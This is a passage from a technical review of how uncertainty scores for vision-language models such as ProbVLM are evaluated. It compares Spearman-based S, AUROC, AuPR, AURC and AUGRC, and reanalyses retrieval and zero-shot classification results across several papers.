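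The two versions of S therefore have opposite signs. A value of −0.9 is good in the ProbVLM paper and very bad in the paper by Ju and colleagues. The main results table in the latter could also confuse readers, because it describes S as a correlation "between uncertainty and prediction error", while their S measures a relation that is much easier to satisfy.

In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 predictions, which an uncertainty score sorts into ten groups of 100. From the most certain group to the least certain, 70, 69, 68 and so on down to 61 predictions are correct, so overall accuracy is 65.5%. Rejecting the least certain group raises accuracy to 66%, and each further rejection adds half a percentage point, up to 70% when only the most certain group remains. Because accuracy rises with every rejection, the rejection-level S is exactly 1. The group-level values are also perfect,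 with S = −1 and −SR² = 1.

Yet the score barely helps to distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. The most certain tenth of the predictions is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 39% for the least certain tenth. With 100 predictions per group, the standard error of each group's accuracy would be almost 5 points, so a real experiment of this size could not confirm the one-point steps between neighboring groups.

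### Why extreme values of S are common

The S values in the paper by Ju and colleagues appear to come from only ten points. For n = 10 the formula is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{165}$$

Since Σd² is even, the highest possible values of S are 1, 0.988, 0.976, 0.964 and 0.952. The values that Ju and colleagues print with a standard deviation of zero all fit this grid. For example, 0.988 corresponds to Σd² = 2, 0.806 to 32 and 0.430 to 94. Ten points also match rejection rates from 0% to 90% in steps of 10%. The paper doesn't state the number of points, so ten is an inference, but the grid is coarse enough that the values are very unlikely to all fit it by chance. With ten points, an S of 0.988 means that only one pair of neighbouring accuracies is out of order.

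The ten points are not independent measurements either, because each retained set is contained in the one before it. Each point on the curve is a running average over the groups, starting with the most certain one. Removing a group raises the retained accuracy whenever that group is less accurate than the average of the groups that remain, so the curve can rise at every step even if the groups are not in order of accuracy. If three equal groups have accuracies of 80%, 60% and 65%, from most to least certain, the retained accuracy goes from 68.3% to 70% to 80%. The rejection-level S is 1, but the group-level S is only −0.5.

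This averaging produces extreme values of S even for a score unrelated to error. Suppose the accuracies of ten equal groups differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. Each of the nine steps in the curve is then equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, so S = 1 and S = −1 each have a chance of 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. For ten unrelated measurements, each would have a chance of 1 in 3,628,800. Values close to the extremes also become more common, because the whole curve can tilt upwards if the most certain predictions happen to be slightly more accurate, or downwards if they happen to be slightly less accurate.

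In one of Ju and colleagues' entries for ProbVLM, S averages 0.035 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.871. Since S lies between −1 and 1, its absolute value must average at least 0.6 across the runs. An average near zero can therefore come from runs with strong correlations in opposite directions.

Ju and colleagues also report accuracy at 90% rejection next to S, which supplies some of the missing information about size. This is the accuracy of the most certain tenth of predictions, 70% in the example. Readers have to compare it with the accuracy before rejection, and it doesn't measure how the score orders the other nine tenths. It is also noisier than overall accuracy because it uses only a tenth of the predictions. If 1,000 predictions remain and 80% of them are correct, the standard error is about 1.3 points. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation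 Methods* (2025), which deals with text generation, cites a report that including rejection rates above 50% in the area under a rejection curve causes artefacts.

### Single predictions

The most direct test asks whether a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a right one. AUROC for error detection is the probability of this for a randomly chosen pair, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

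An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the order is reversed. The ten-group example has 345 wrong and 655 right predictions, which form 225,975 pairs. The wrong prediction is in the less certain group in 109,980 of these pairs, in the more certain group in 93,480, and in the same group in 22,515. The AUROC is therefore 0.54.

The Pearson correlation between group number and error, coded as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, is 0.06. Spearman's correlation over individual predictions is the same. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual predictions, which is why a correlation of 0.06 can rise to 1.

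Spearman's correlation over single predictions closely follows AUROC. *Addressing Pitfalls* notes that the two are equivalent when each answer has a discrete label such as right or wrong. For a large sample with error rate p and no ties in the score, the relation is

$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,(2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

The factor in front limits how high ρ can go. A perfect uncertainty score reaches a ρ of 0.82 when the error rate is 34.5%, but only 0.38 when it is 5%, so an excellent score may have only a modest correlation with error on an accurate model. AUROC can reach 1 at any error rate. For this reason, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of wrong tool calls by language models, prefers AUROC for comparing models with different error rates.

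A further problem with Pearson's correlation is that it depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) shows that rescaling a score can change its Pearson correlation with error without changing the order of any predictions. In one test on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the score with the higher Pearson correlation (0.497 against 0.353) was worse at ranking errors.

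Lin and colleagues report AUROC together with two other measures. One of them, FPR95, is the share of wrong predictions accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the right ones. Lower is better, and a random order gives 95%. In the example it is 93.9%. FPR95 covers only a single, rather lenient threshold, so it can lead to different conclusions from AUROC.

AuPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. With right predictions as the positive class, precision is the share of retained predictions that are right, and recall is the share of all right predictions that the system retains:

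$$\text{AuPR} = \int_0^1 \text{Precision}(R)\, dR$$

If the ordering is random, precision equals the model's accuracy at every threshold, so the chance level for AuPR is the accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' results for ProbVLM on ImageNet, AuPR and accuracy are both 61.8%, while AUROC is 50.2%, about chance level. Someone who read only the AuPR could mistake a random ordering for a moderately useful one.

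### Why AuPR cannot compare models of different accuracy

A more accurate model has a higher chance-level AuPR, so its AuPR can be higher even if its uncertainty score is worse. In Lin and colleagues' tests on EuroSAT, a refitted PCME++ model gets an AuPR of 99.80%, almost all of it due to the model's 98.75% accuracy. Their own method, ICPE, uses a CLIP model with an accuracy of 35.99% and gets an AuPR of 94.14%. But ICPE has the higher AUROC, at 96.37% compared with 89.31% for PCME++.

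*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* divides AuPR by its chance level. This ratio measures improvement over random guessing, but its maximum still depends on accuracy. On EuroSAT, the maximum would be 1.01 for PCME++ and 2.78 for ICPE, so even a perfect result for PCME++ would score lower than a mediocre one for ICPE.

Some studies treat errors as the positive class instead. The chance level is then the error rate, so AuPR can improve because the model makes more mistakes. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) raises this objection and finds that differences in AuPR between models on the same dataset are usually similar to their differences in classification performance. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, add that this version of AuPR typically peaks at the start of training, when the classifier fails most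 often.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that the choice between AUROC and AuPR should depend on how people will use the model, and rejects the common argument that AuPR suits datasets in which one class is rare. AuPR is still a valid way to compare uncertainty scores on a fixed set of predictions, because every score has the same chance level.

### The risk-coverage curve

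Coverage is the share of predictions that a system retains, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve is the accuracy-rejection curve in another form, since risk is one minus accuracy and coverage is one minus the rejected fraction. The area under it, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the version for N predictions in order of increasing uncertainty:

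$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

where R_k is the error rate among the k most certain predictions. Lower is better. Unlike the rejection-level S, AURC depends on how far accuracy rises, so it would have added useful information to the curves that Ju and colleagues plot.

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for failure detection because it combines the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking in one number. Two years later, several of the same researchers showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) that AURC gives too much weight to errors among the most certain predictions. An error at position r in the ranking raises the selective risk from that position onward, and the increase is largest when few predictions are included. With 1,000 predictions, an error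 at position 1 adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error at position 500.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Traub and colleagues compared two methods, DG-Res and MCD-PE. DG-Res was more accurate and ranked errors better, but MCD-PE had the better AURC because of a handful of confident errors. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may magnify faults in the test labels.

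They propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, AUGRC. It divides the number of retained errors by the total number of predictions, including the rejected ones. An error in first place then has only twice the weight of one in 500th place. For right-or-wrong labels and accuracy a, AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

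The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is half the probability that two randomly drawn predictions are both wrong, or that only one is wrong and it has the lower uncertainty. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) with AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the datasets.

For scores that rank the same predictions, however, AUGRC gives the same order as AUROC, because a is fixed and AUGRC then depends only on AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease prediction, makes this point and therefore reports AUROC together with results at a chosen threshold. In one of its tests, one score did better on the whole-curve measure and the other did better at the threshold, but the difference at the threshold was too uncertain to be conclusive.

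The table shows all the measures for the ten-group example and for a steeper score for a model with the same accuracy, where the groups have 97, 90, 83 and so on down to 34 correct predictions. The areas are calculated assuming a random order within each group.

| Measure | Ideal | Random order | 70 to 61 correct | 97 to 34 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-level S | −1 | 0 on average | −1 | −1 |
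| −SR² | 1 | 0 on average | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection-level S | +1 | 0 on average | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy at 90% rejection | 100% | 65.5% | 70% | 97% |
| Spearman's correlation over single predictions | 0.82 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| FPR95 | 0% | 95% | 93.9% | 81.6% |
| AuPR, right predictions positive | 100% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 85.7% |
| AURC | 0.068 | 0.345 | 0.320 | 0.173 |
| AUGRC | 0.060 | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.115 |

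The first three measures cannot tell the two scores apart, although one is almost random and the other would be of real use.

AURC and AUGRC don't reach zero even for a perfect uncertainty score, because a system that retains all its predictions also retains its errors. Some studies subtract the best possible AURC to isolate the quality of the ranking, but Traub and colleagues cite earlier findings that the result, e-AURC, still depends on accuracy. Estimates of AURC from a finite test set are generally biased, according to *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024).

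All these measures count every error equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even when one makes errors with worse consequences, and that the system with the better AURC can score worse on a measure based on those consequences.

### When a method also changes the predictions

AUROC is easiest to interpret when all the uncertainty scores rank the same predictions. Heads that classify with the original embedding keep those predictions fixed, but BayesVLM and a refitted PCME++ can change the top class and therefore the set of errors to detect.

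Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues that AUROC and AuPR are fair only when the underlying predictions are the same, and that using them in other cases encourages methods that reduce accuracy. A model can raise its AUROC by making additional mistakes that are easy to detect, which makes it less useful. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) replies that this happens mainly in artificial cases. Across 484 real models, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

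That result shows that AUROC doesn't systematically favour inaccurate models, but a comparison between two particular methods can still mislead, as Jaeger and colleagues found. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict whether the classifier is right, had a better AUROC than a softmax baseline with dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and AURC favoured the baseline on both datasets, narrowly on CIFAR-10 (0.00523 against 0.00532) and by more on CIFAR-100 (0.0670 against 0.0727). A study that compares methods with different predictions should therefore report accuracy next to AUROC, or use a measure such as AUGRC that includes both.

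### What the test labels and baselines leave out

Some evaluations test whether uncertainty is higher for images from an unfamiliar dataset, rather than for errors. Jaeger and colleagues object that this is a different task. A score can do well by flagging unfamiliar images that the model classifies correctly, and detecting errors on familiar images does not improve its result. A high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar data therefore does not show that a score detects errors well. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) tries to cover both tasks with DS-AURC, a version of AURC for systems that use two separate scores, each with its own threshold.

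Computers store softmax probabilities with limited precision, so very high confidences can round to exactly 1, which erases their ranking. For one vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit and 69.3% with 16-bit. A new method could therefore appear to beat the softmax baseline only because the study stored the baseline's probabilities with too little precision.

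CLIP can have the same problem. With its multiplier of 100 and two candidate classes, the top probability rounds to 1 in 16-bit arithmetic once the two cosines differ by about 0.083. In 32-bit arithmetic they have to differ by about 0.17, which should be much rarer because CLIP's cosines are usually close together.

Rounding also creates ties, which software may break by the order in which the images are stored. *ShiftGuard* avoids this by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) does the same for AUGRC and warns that even the rule for computing the area can change which of two models ranks higher.

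## Does ProbVLM's uncertainty track error?

ProbVLM's uncertainty is usually higher for queries the model gets wrong in image-text retrieval, the task its developers chose for testing. In zero-shot classification, the correlation between its epistemic score and error ranges from perfect to fully reversed. In some settings, retraining the same head with a different random seed reversed the direction of the correlation.

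### The first retrieval tests

Upadhyay and colleagues trained ProbVLM heads on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five captions each. They then tested the heads on COCO and three other datasets: Flickr30k, which resembles COCO, Oxford Flowers, which contains only flowers, and CUB, which contains only birds. These are the group-level S values, for which −1 is ideal:

| Model and direction | COCO | Flickr30k | Flowers | CUB |
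|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image-to-text | −0.99 | −0.70 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| CLIP, text-to-image | −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.99 | −0.89 |
| BLIP, image-to-text | −0.87 | −0.79 | −0.74 | −0.66 |
| BLIP, text-to-image | −0.43 | −0.38 | −0.31 | −0.22 |

All sixteen values have the right sign. If a score were unrelated to error and each test used five uncertainty levels, eight independent tests would all give negative values about once in 400 attempts. The eight CLIP tests shared the same pair of heads, so they were not independent, but their agreement is still evidence that the score is related to error.

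The individual values are less convincing. For text-to-image retrieval on COCO, CLIP's S was only −0.30, and an unrelated score would do at least that well about a third of the time. This weak result is surprising because the heads were trained on COCO. The paper also gives a single value for each test, so readers cannot tell how much S would change if someone retrained the heads. (The text attributes the best result on Flowers to image-to-text retrieval, but the table lists it under text-to-image.)

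Upadhyay and colleagues compared ProbVLM with three older methods that they adapted to frozen encoders. PFE, from face recognition, keeps the original embedding as the mean and learns a Gaussian width around it. PCME, the predecessor of PCME++, learns widths with a matching loss. Test-time augmentation, which requires no training, alters the image or masks words in the caption several times and measures how much the output varies.

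All four methods used the same embeddings, so they had the same retrieval errors to predict. With CLIP, PFE had an S of +0.79 for text-to-image retrieval on COCO, meaning that recall tended to be higher for the captions it marked as less certain. PFE also had +0.60 for image-to-text retrieval on Flowers, and PCME had +0.30 for text-to-image retrieval on both COCO and CUB. ProbVLM and test-time augmentation had no positive values, though one of test-time augmentation's was zero. With BLIP, every method's S was negative in every test, as it should be, but ProbVLM's lead was often small. For text-to-image retrieval on COCO, its S was −0.43, compared with −0.39 for PFE.

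Another experiment tested whether average uncertainty predicts average error. Upadhyay and colleagues took CLIP models fine-tuned on three of the datasets and measured their mean uncertainty on images from the fourth. For three of the four target datasets, the model with the lowest uncertainty had the highest Recall@1. On Flowers, the least uncertain model came second, with a Recall@1 of 47.9% compared with 49.5% for the best model.

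However, the appendix gives different results for the model fine-tuned on CUB. Its Recall@1 is 54.5% instead of 37.7% on Flowers, and 68.9% instead of 25.8% on Flickr30k. If the appendix is correct, the most uncertain of the three models on Flowers had the highest Recall@1 and the least uncertain had the lowest.

### Which variance did the 2023 tests score?

Upadhyay and colleagues define an aleatoric variance, an epistemic variance and their sum, but they don't state which one they used in the retrieval tests. They most likely used the sum, because they present it as the method's total uncertainty.

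If they did use the sum, the results probably reflect the aleatoric part. The predicted width has to cover some of the gap between an image's embedding and its caption's, and this gap is large in CLIP. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3, a typical value for a good match, have a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. The spread of the head's reconstructions under dropout is probably much smaller. The 2023 results are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that ProbVLM's epistemic score tracks error.

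### Retrieval retests

Two later papers retrained ProbVLM as a baseline for their own methods, GroVE (Venkataramanan and colleagues) and AsymVLM (Ju and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the group-level S for ProbVLM on CLIP in the original ProbVLM paper and in these two.

| Dataset and direction | 2023 tests | GroVE paper | AsymVLM paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, image-to-text | −0.99 | −0.72 | −0.98 |
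| COCO, text-to-image | −0.30 | +0.09 | −1.00 |
| Flickr30k, image-to-text | −0.70 | −0.79 | −0.91 |
| Flickr30k, text-to-image | −0.70 | −0.54 | −0.99 |
| Flowers, image-to-text | −0.90 | −0.78 | Not tested |
| Flowers, text-to-image | −0.99 | −0.60 | Not tested |
| CUB, image-to-text | −0.60 | −0.33 | Not tested |
| CUB, text-to-image | −0.89 | −0.92 | Not tested |

(The main table in the AsymVLM paper swaps the headings for the two directions. The values here follow its appendix, where CLIP's recall on COCO is 50.0% for image-to-text and 30.4% for text-to-image retrieval. Upadhyay and colleagues measured 50.6% and 30.1%.)

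The retests mostly confirm that errors increase with ProbVLM's uncertainty, but not how strongly. For text-to-image retrieval on COCO, three studies of ProbVLM on CLIP found a weak correlation, no correlation and a perfect correlation. The AsymVLM paper may have obtained a better result because it explicitly scores the aleatoric uncertainty of the text embeddings, and captions are often ambiguous.

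The GroVE paper also changed retrieval by ranking candidates with the Wasserstein distance, which compares the widths of two distributions as well as their centres. The head can therefore affect which item ranks first, and so which queries count as errors. The GroVE paper trained with batches of 64 pairs, while the AsymVLM paper used batches of 2,048. No study has varied these choices one at a time.

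Venkataramanan and colleagues used the cosine distance between the image and text embeddings as a baseline, which requires no head. It had a better S than ProbVLM in all eight tests, which covered COCO and Flickr30k, both retrieval directions, and both CLIP and BLIP. For text-to-image retrieval on COCO with CLIP, its S was −0.80, compared with +0.09 for ProbVLM. They suggest that cosine distance works well on these datasets because CLIP and BLIP were trained on many similar everyday scenes.

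On the bird and flower datasets, ProbVLM did better than cosine distance in seven of the eight tests. The largest difference was for text-to-image retrieval on CUB with CLIP, where S was +0.60 for cosine distance and −0.92 for ProbVLM. A trained head may be more useful for specialised images, where the encoder's similarities predict its errors poorly.

ProbVLM needs enough training data for its uncertainty to track error. When Venkataramanan and colleagues trained it on only three images from each of 150 bird species, −SR² fell to −0.12 for image-to-text and −0.43 for text-to-image retrieval. Negative values mean that recall tended to rise with uncertainty. GroVE, which they designed partly for such cases, reached 0.35 and 0.31 on the same data.

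Ju and colleagues (2025) also tested ProbVLM with SigLIP and on 200,000 captioned web images from Conceptual Captions. Across all their datasets and both encoders, its S ranged from −0.64 to −1.00. Over five training runs of each head, the standard deviation of S was at most about 0.15. In their setting, then, ProbVLM's aleatoric score for text had a stable relation to retrieval errors.

### The design of the 2026 classification tests

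Ju and colleagues (2026) tested only ProbVLM's epistemic score, the variance of the head's reconstructions over ten dropout passes. They used it to rank zero-shot image classifications, not retrieval results.

The evaluation used six benchmarks. ImageNet has 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes, Food101 has photographs of dishes, and CIFAR-100 has images of only 32 × 32 pixels. The other three differ more from ordinary photographs. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

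Every prediction came from the original embeddings, so for a given encoder and benchmark, all the uncertainty scores ranked the same set of right and wrong answers.

ProbVLM also needs image-text pairs for training. Ju and colleagues used Conceptual Captions, DataComp and LAION-2B as proxies for the encoder's full pretraining data. All three consist of web images and text, and Conceptual Captions is the most carefully cleaned. The results for the main encoder, CLIP ViT-B/32, come from heads trained on 500,000 pairs. The researchers ran every experiment with five random seeds.

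Ju and colleagues trained the head on each of the 500,000 pairs about 1,600 times (400,000 steps of 2,048 pairs), whereas Upadhyay and colleagues made 100 passes through their data in the original ProbVLM paper. Ju and colleagues do not report whether shorter training would have given a better uncertainty score.

### Results for ProbVLM

The table shows the rejection-level S, for which +1 is ideal, with its standard deviation over the five seeds. The last column gives the results for Monte Carlo dropout in the encoder, which doesn't use a proxy dataset.

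| Encoder and benchmark | ProbVLM, Conceptual Captions | ProbVLM, DataComp | ProbVLM, LAION | Encoder dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP ViT-B/32** | | | | |
| ImageNet | 0.49 ± 0.18 | 0.29 ± 0.59 | 0.42 ± 0.74 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Food101 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.37 | 0.47 ± 0.54 | 0.89 ± 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 ± 0.20 | 0.82 ± 0.24 | 0.32 ± 0.39 | 0.97 ± 0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.51 ± 0.54 | −0.05 ± 0.81 | 0.74 ± 0.47 |
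| ImageNet-R | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.55 | 0.28 ± 0.72 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.87 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| **CLIP ViT-L/14** | | | | |
| ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | −0.23 ± 0.73 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Food101 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.29 | 0.14 ± 0.57 | 0.62 ± 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.59 ± 0.56 | 0.61 ± 0.70 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| ObjectNet | 0.73 ± 0.43 | −0.87 ± 0.10 | −0.22 ± 0.80 | 0.97 ± 0.06 |
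| ImageNet-R | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | −0.53 ± 0.46 | 0.88 ± 0.22 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | −0.54 ± 0.46 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| **SigLIP ViT-B/16** | | | | |
| ImageNet | −1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.61 ± 0.68 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | −0.77 ± 0.25 |
| Food101 | 0.36 ± 0.68 | −0.32 ± 0.83 | −0.46 ± 0.62 | 0.16 ± 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.52 | 0.68 ± 0.44 | −0.14 ± 0.53 |
| ObjectNet | −1.00 ± 0.00 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | −0.64 ± 0.37 | 0.54 ± 0.29 |
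| ImageNet-R | 0.59 ± 0.37 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.65 ± 0.57 | 0.94 ± 0.05 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.75 ± 0.18 | 0.94 ± 0.07 | 0.34 ± 0.60 | 0.91 ± 0.15 |

ProbVLM's average S is negative in 13 of its 54 entries. Seven of these are for SigLIP, although SigLIP accounts for only a third of the entries. (The table in the paper is labelled SigLIP, but the checkpoint it names is from SigLIP 2, a successor with additional training objectives.)

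The choice of proxy dataset also strongly affects the results. On the two CLIP encoders, heads trained on Conceptual Captions have a positive average S on every benchmark, and nine of the twelve values are above 0.9. For heads trained on LAION, the twelve values range from −0.54 to 0.61. LAION was the worst of the three proxies for ProbVLM, which is surprising because the ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 encoders were pretrained on LAION-2B. Ju and colleagues point to the noise in LAION, where many texts describe their images poorly.

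A larger encoder did not consistently improve S. On ImageNet, with heads trained on Conceptual Captions, S rose from 0.49 for ViT-B/32 to 1.00 for ViT-L/14. On ObjectNet, with heads trained on DataComp, S fell from 0.51 to −0.87.

Rejecting the least certain 90% of predictions left ViT-L/14 with 58.7% accuracy on ObjectNet using uncertainty from ProbVLM's DataComp head, and 77.5% using encoder dropout. The predictions kept using ProbVLM contained almost twice as many errors as those kept using dropout.

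For SigLIP on ImageNet, heads trained on Conceptual Captions and LAION had an S of −1.00 in all five runs, so accuracy fell every time the researchers rejected another group of uncertain predictions. Accuracy on the most certain tenth was 74.5% and 74.9%. The paper's tables don't list accuracy before rejection, but it must have been above 77.1%, because another score in the same table had an S of −0.95 and ended at 77.1% accuracy. With ten rejection levels, an S that low is possible only if accuracy ends lower than it started. ProbVLM's most certain tenth was therefore at least two percentage points less accurate than the full set of predictions.

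### What a standard deviation of 0.8 means

A standard deviation of 0.8 is close to the largest possible for S. In the two ViT-B/32 entries with the largest spread (ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch with LAION), the mean and standard deviation imply that at least two of the five runs had a positive S and at least two had a negative one. Within each entry, the runs had the same encoder, images, predictions and training method, and differed only in random choices such as the head's starting weights and the order of the training pairs.

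A single trained head could therefore show a strong positive correlation just as easily as a strong negative one, so publishing only one run would be misleading. Someone who trains a single head needs labelled test images to find out which sign they got.

A PFE result in the AsymVLM paper shows such a reversal especially clearly. For text-to-image retrieval on the Conceptual Captions subset, Ju and colleagues (2025) report a group-level S of −0.595 ± 0.798 and an R² of 0.988 ± 0.008 for PFE. The high R² means that recall changed almost linearly in every run, so each S must have been close to −1 or +1. Four runs at −1 and one at +1 would give a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, almost exactly the reported values, so one of the five heads seems to have learned a nearly perfectly reversed uncertainty.

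Rejection-level S ignores the size of a change, so it can change sign without a large change in accuracy. For the ViT-B/32 heads trained on LAION, accuracy at 90% rejection on ImageNet-Sketch was 51.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The large spread in S on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore more consistent with uncertainty scores that contain little information about error than with scores that are sometimes excellent and sometimes harmful.

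The SigLIP results on ImageNet show a different kind of failure. With Conceptual Captions or LAION, S had the wrong sign for all five heads, so retraining with another seed would not help. However, heads trained on DataComp had a positive average S on the same benchmark, and a Conceptual Captions head that failed on ImageNet had an S of 0.99 on CIFAR-100. Reversing the score would therefore correct the failures on ImageNet but cause new ones where the sign was already right.

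The standard deviation is above 0.5 in 20 of ProbVLM's 54 entries, none of which are among the twelve for CLIP with Conceptual Captions, so retraining is a serious problem in some settings but not in all. A developer could detect the problem without labels by training several heads and checking whether they rank the same images similarly. But agreement alone would not show that the uncertainty tracks error, because the SigLIP heads agreed on the wrong direction.

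### Results for Monte Carlo dropout in the encoder

Encoder dropout was more reliable than ProbVLM on the two CLIP models. Its average S was positive on all six benchmarks for both models, and on ImageNet it was 0.995 for ViT-B/32 and 1.000 for ViT-L/14. With ViT-B/32, the tenth of ImageNet predictions that encoder dropout rated most certain were 71.0% correct, compared with 66.1% to 67.0% for the three ProbVLM heads. By the same reasoning as for SigLIP, accuracy before rejection must have been below 67.2%, so rejection with encoder dropout raised it by at least 3.8 points, and rejection with ProbVLM raised it by less, if at all.

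This method has no head to retrain, but its results still varied between seeds. On ObjectNet with ViT-B/32, S was 0.743 ± 0.472, and accuracy at 90% rejection was 54.3% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Rejecting 90% of the 50,000 predictions leaves the 5,000 most certain, for which sampling error would be only about 0.7 points. The choice of which units to switch off therefore seems to have affected the ranking systematically. More than ten passes might reduce this effect, but Ju and colleagues (2026) did not test other numbers.

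On SigLIP, encoder dropout also failed on some benchmarks, so the failures are not specific to ProbVLM. Its S was −0.77 on ImageNet and −0.14 on CIFAR-100, but above 0.9 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The density score that Ju and colleagues propose also failed on SigLIP, with an S of −0.69 on ImageNet with Conceptual Captions.

### Limits of the 2026 comparison

Ju and colleagues (2026) developed a rival to ProbVLM, so they had more reason to optimise their own method than to optimise ProbVLM. They trained ProbVLM with its original learning rate but for much longer, and they do not report looking for settings that make its epistemic score reliable. But they also published SigLIP results that are unfavourable to their own method, which makes selective reporting less likely. The spread between seeds is also hard to explain by how they presented the results.

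They also left out softmax confidence, which doesn't require a probabilistic head. Adding a head is worthwhile only if it improves on that score or provides information the score lacks. Even where ProbVLM has an S of 1.00, the results don't show whether it does either, because softmax confidence might have reached the same S with a larger gain in accuracy.

Ju and colleagues excluded aleatoric scores for ProbVLM as well as for other methods, so they tested only its epistemic uncertainty, even though they list it as a source of both kinds. Someone who follows the original ProbVLM paper would use the total uncertainty, which may rank images very differently if the aleatoric part is much larger than the epistemic part. The 2026 results are therefore direct evidence about the dropout variance of a ProbVLM head, but only indirect evidence about ProbVLM as its developers use it.

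The retrieval studies have a similar conflict of interest. ProbVLM's developers ran the first tests, and the two retests come from the papers that introduced the competing methods GroVE and AsymVLM. In each paper, the new method had better overall results than ProbVLM.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results can both be right

The studies measured different things, which could explain why their results seem contradictory. The most important difference is probably the uncertainty score. The 2023 score was most likely dominated by the predicted width, which the cross-modal loss trains to be large where images and captions match poorly. In 2026, Ju and colleagues tested the dropout variance, and nothing in ProbVLM's training directly makes that larger where the encoder makes mistakes. The 2023 score could therefore easily track errors even if the dropout variance did not.

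The tasks also test different abilities. A score that only detects vague captions can predict many retrieval errors. In the classification tests, the class texts are the same for every image, so their vagueness cannot help rank the images. The score has to identify images that CLIP misclassifies.

The AsymVLM paper supports this explanation. It scored ProbVLM's aleatoric uncertainty for text in retrieval, and the correlation had the right sign on both CLIP and SigLIP. In the 2026 paper, which scored ProbVLM's epistemic uncertainty for images in classification, the correlation was often unstable. Because the two papers come largely from the same research group, a faulty implementation of ProbVLM is a less likely explanation, although they use different SigLIP models.

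The training data could also explain part of the difference. COCO's captions are short descriptions people wrote for the images, whereas web text often mentions things the image doesn't show. CLIP's strongest classification results, which are as good as the best retrieval results, come from heads trained on Conceptual Captions, the cleanest of the three proxy datasets. The disagreement is largest for heads trained on LAION.

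The metrics also differ, but a stricter metric cannot explain the worse results in 2026, because rejection-level S is often less strict than group-level S. But rejection-level S tends towards extreme values, which makes the reversals look larger than they would if measured by accuracy.

To distinguish between the most important of these explanations, researchers could rank the same classifications by predicted width, dropout variance and their sum, and repeat this over several seeds. The experiment would be simple because every ProbVLM head already outputs both variances. If the width tracked errors and the dropout variance did not, the choice of score would explain most of the disagreement. If neither tracked errors, the task or the training data would be the more likely cause.

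## Do probabilistic heads find wrong predictions better than softmax confidence?

In the most direct comparison so far, probabilistic methods mostly did not find wrong predictions better than softmax confidence. Lin and colleagues tested four of these methods, and on ImageNet all four were worse than softmax confidence at telling wrong predictions from right ones. Softmax confidence also requires no extra module or training. *ViLU* reports a better result for BayesVLM, one of the four. The largest improvements over softmax confidence come from methods that learn from labelled images and don't estimate epistemic uncertainty.

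### Results for four probabilistic methods

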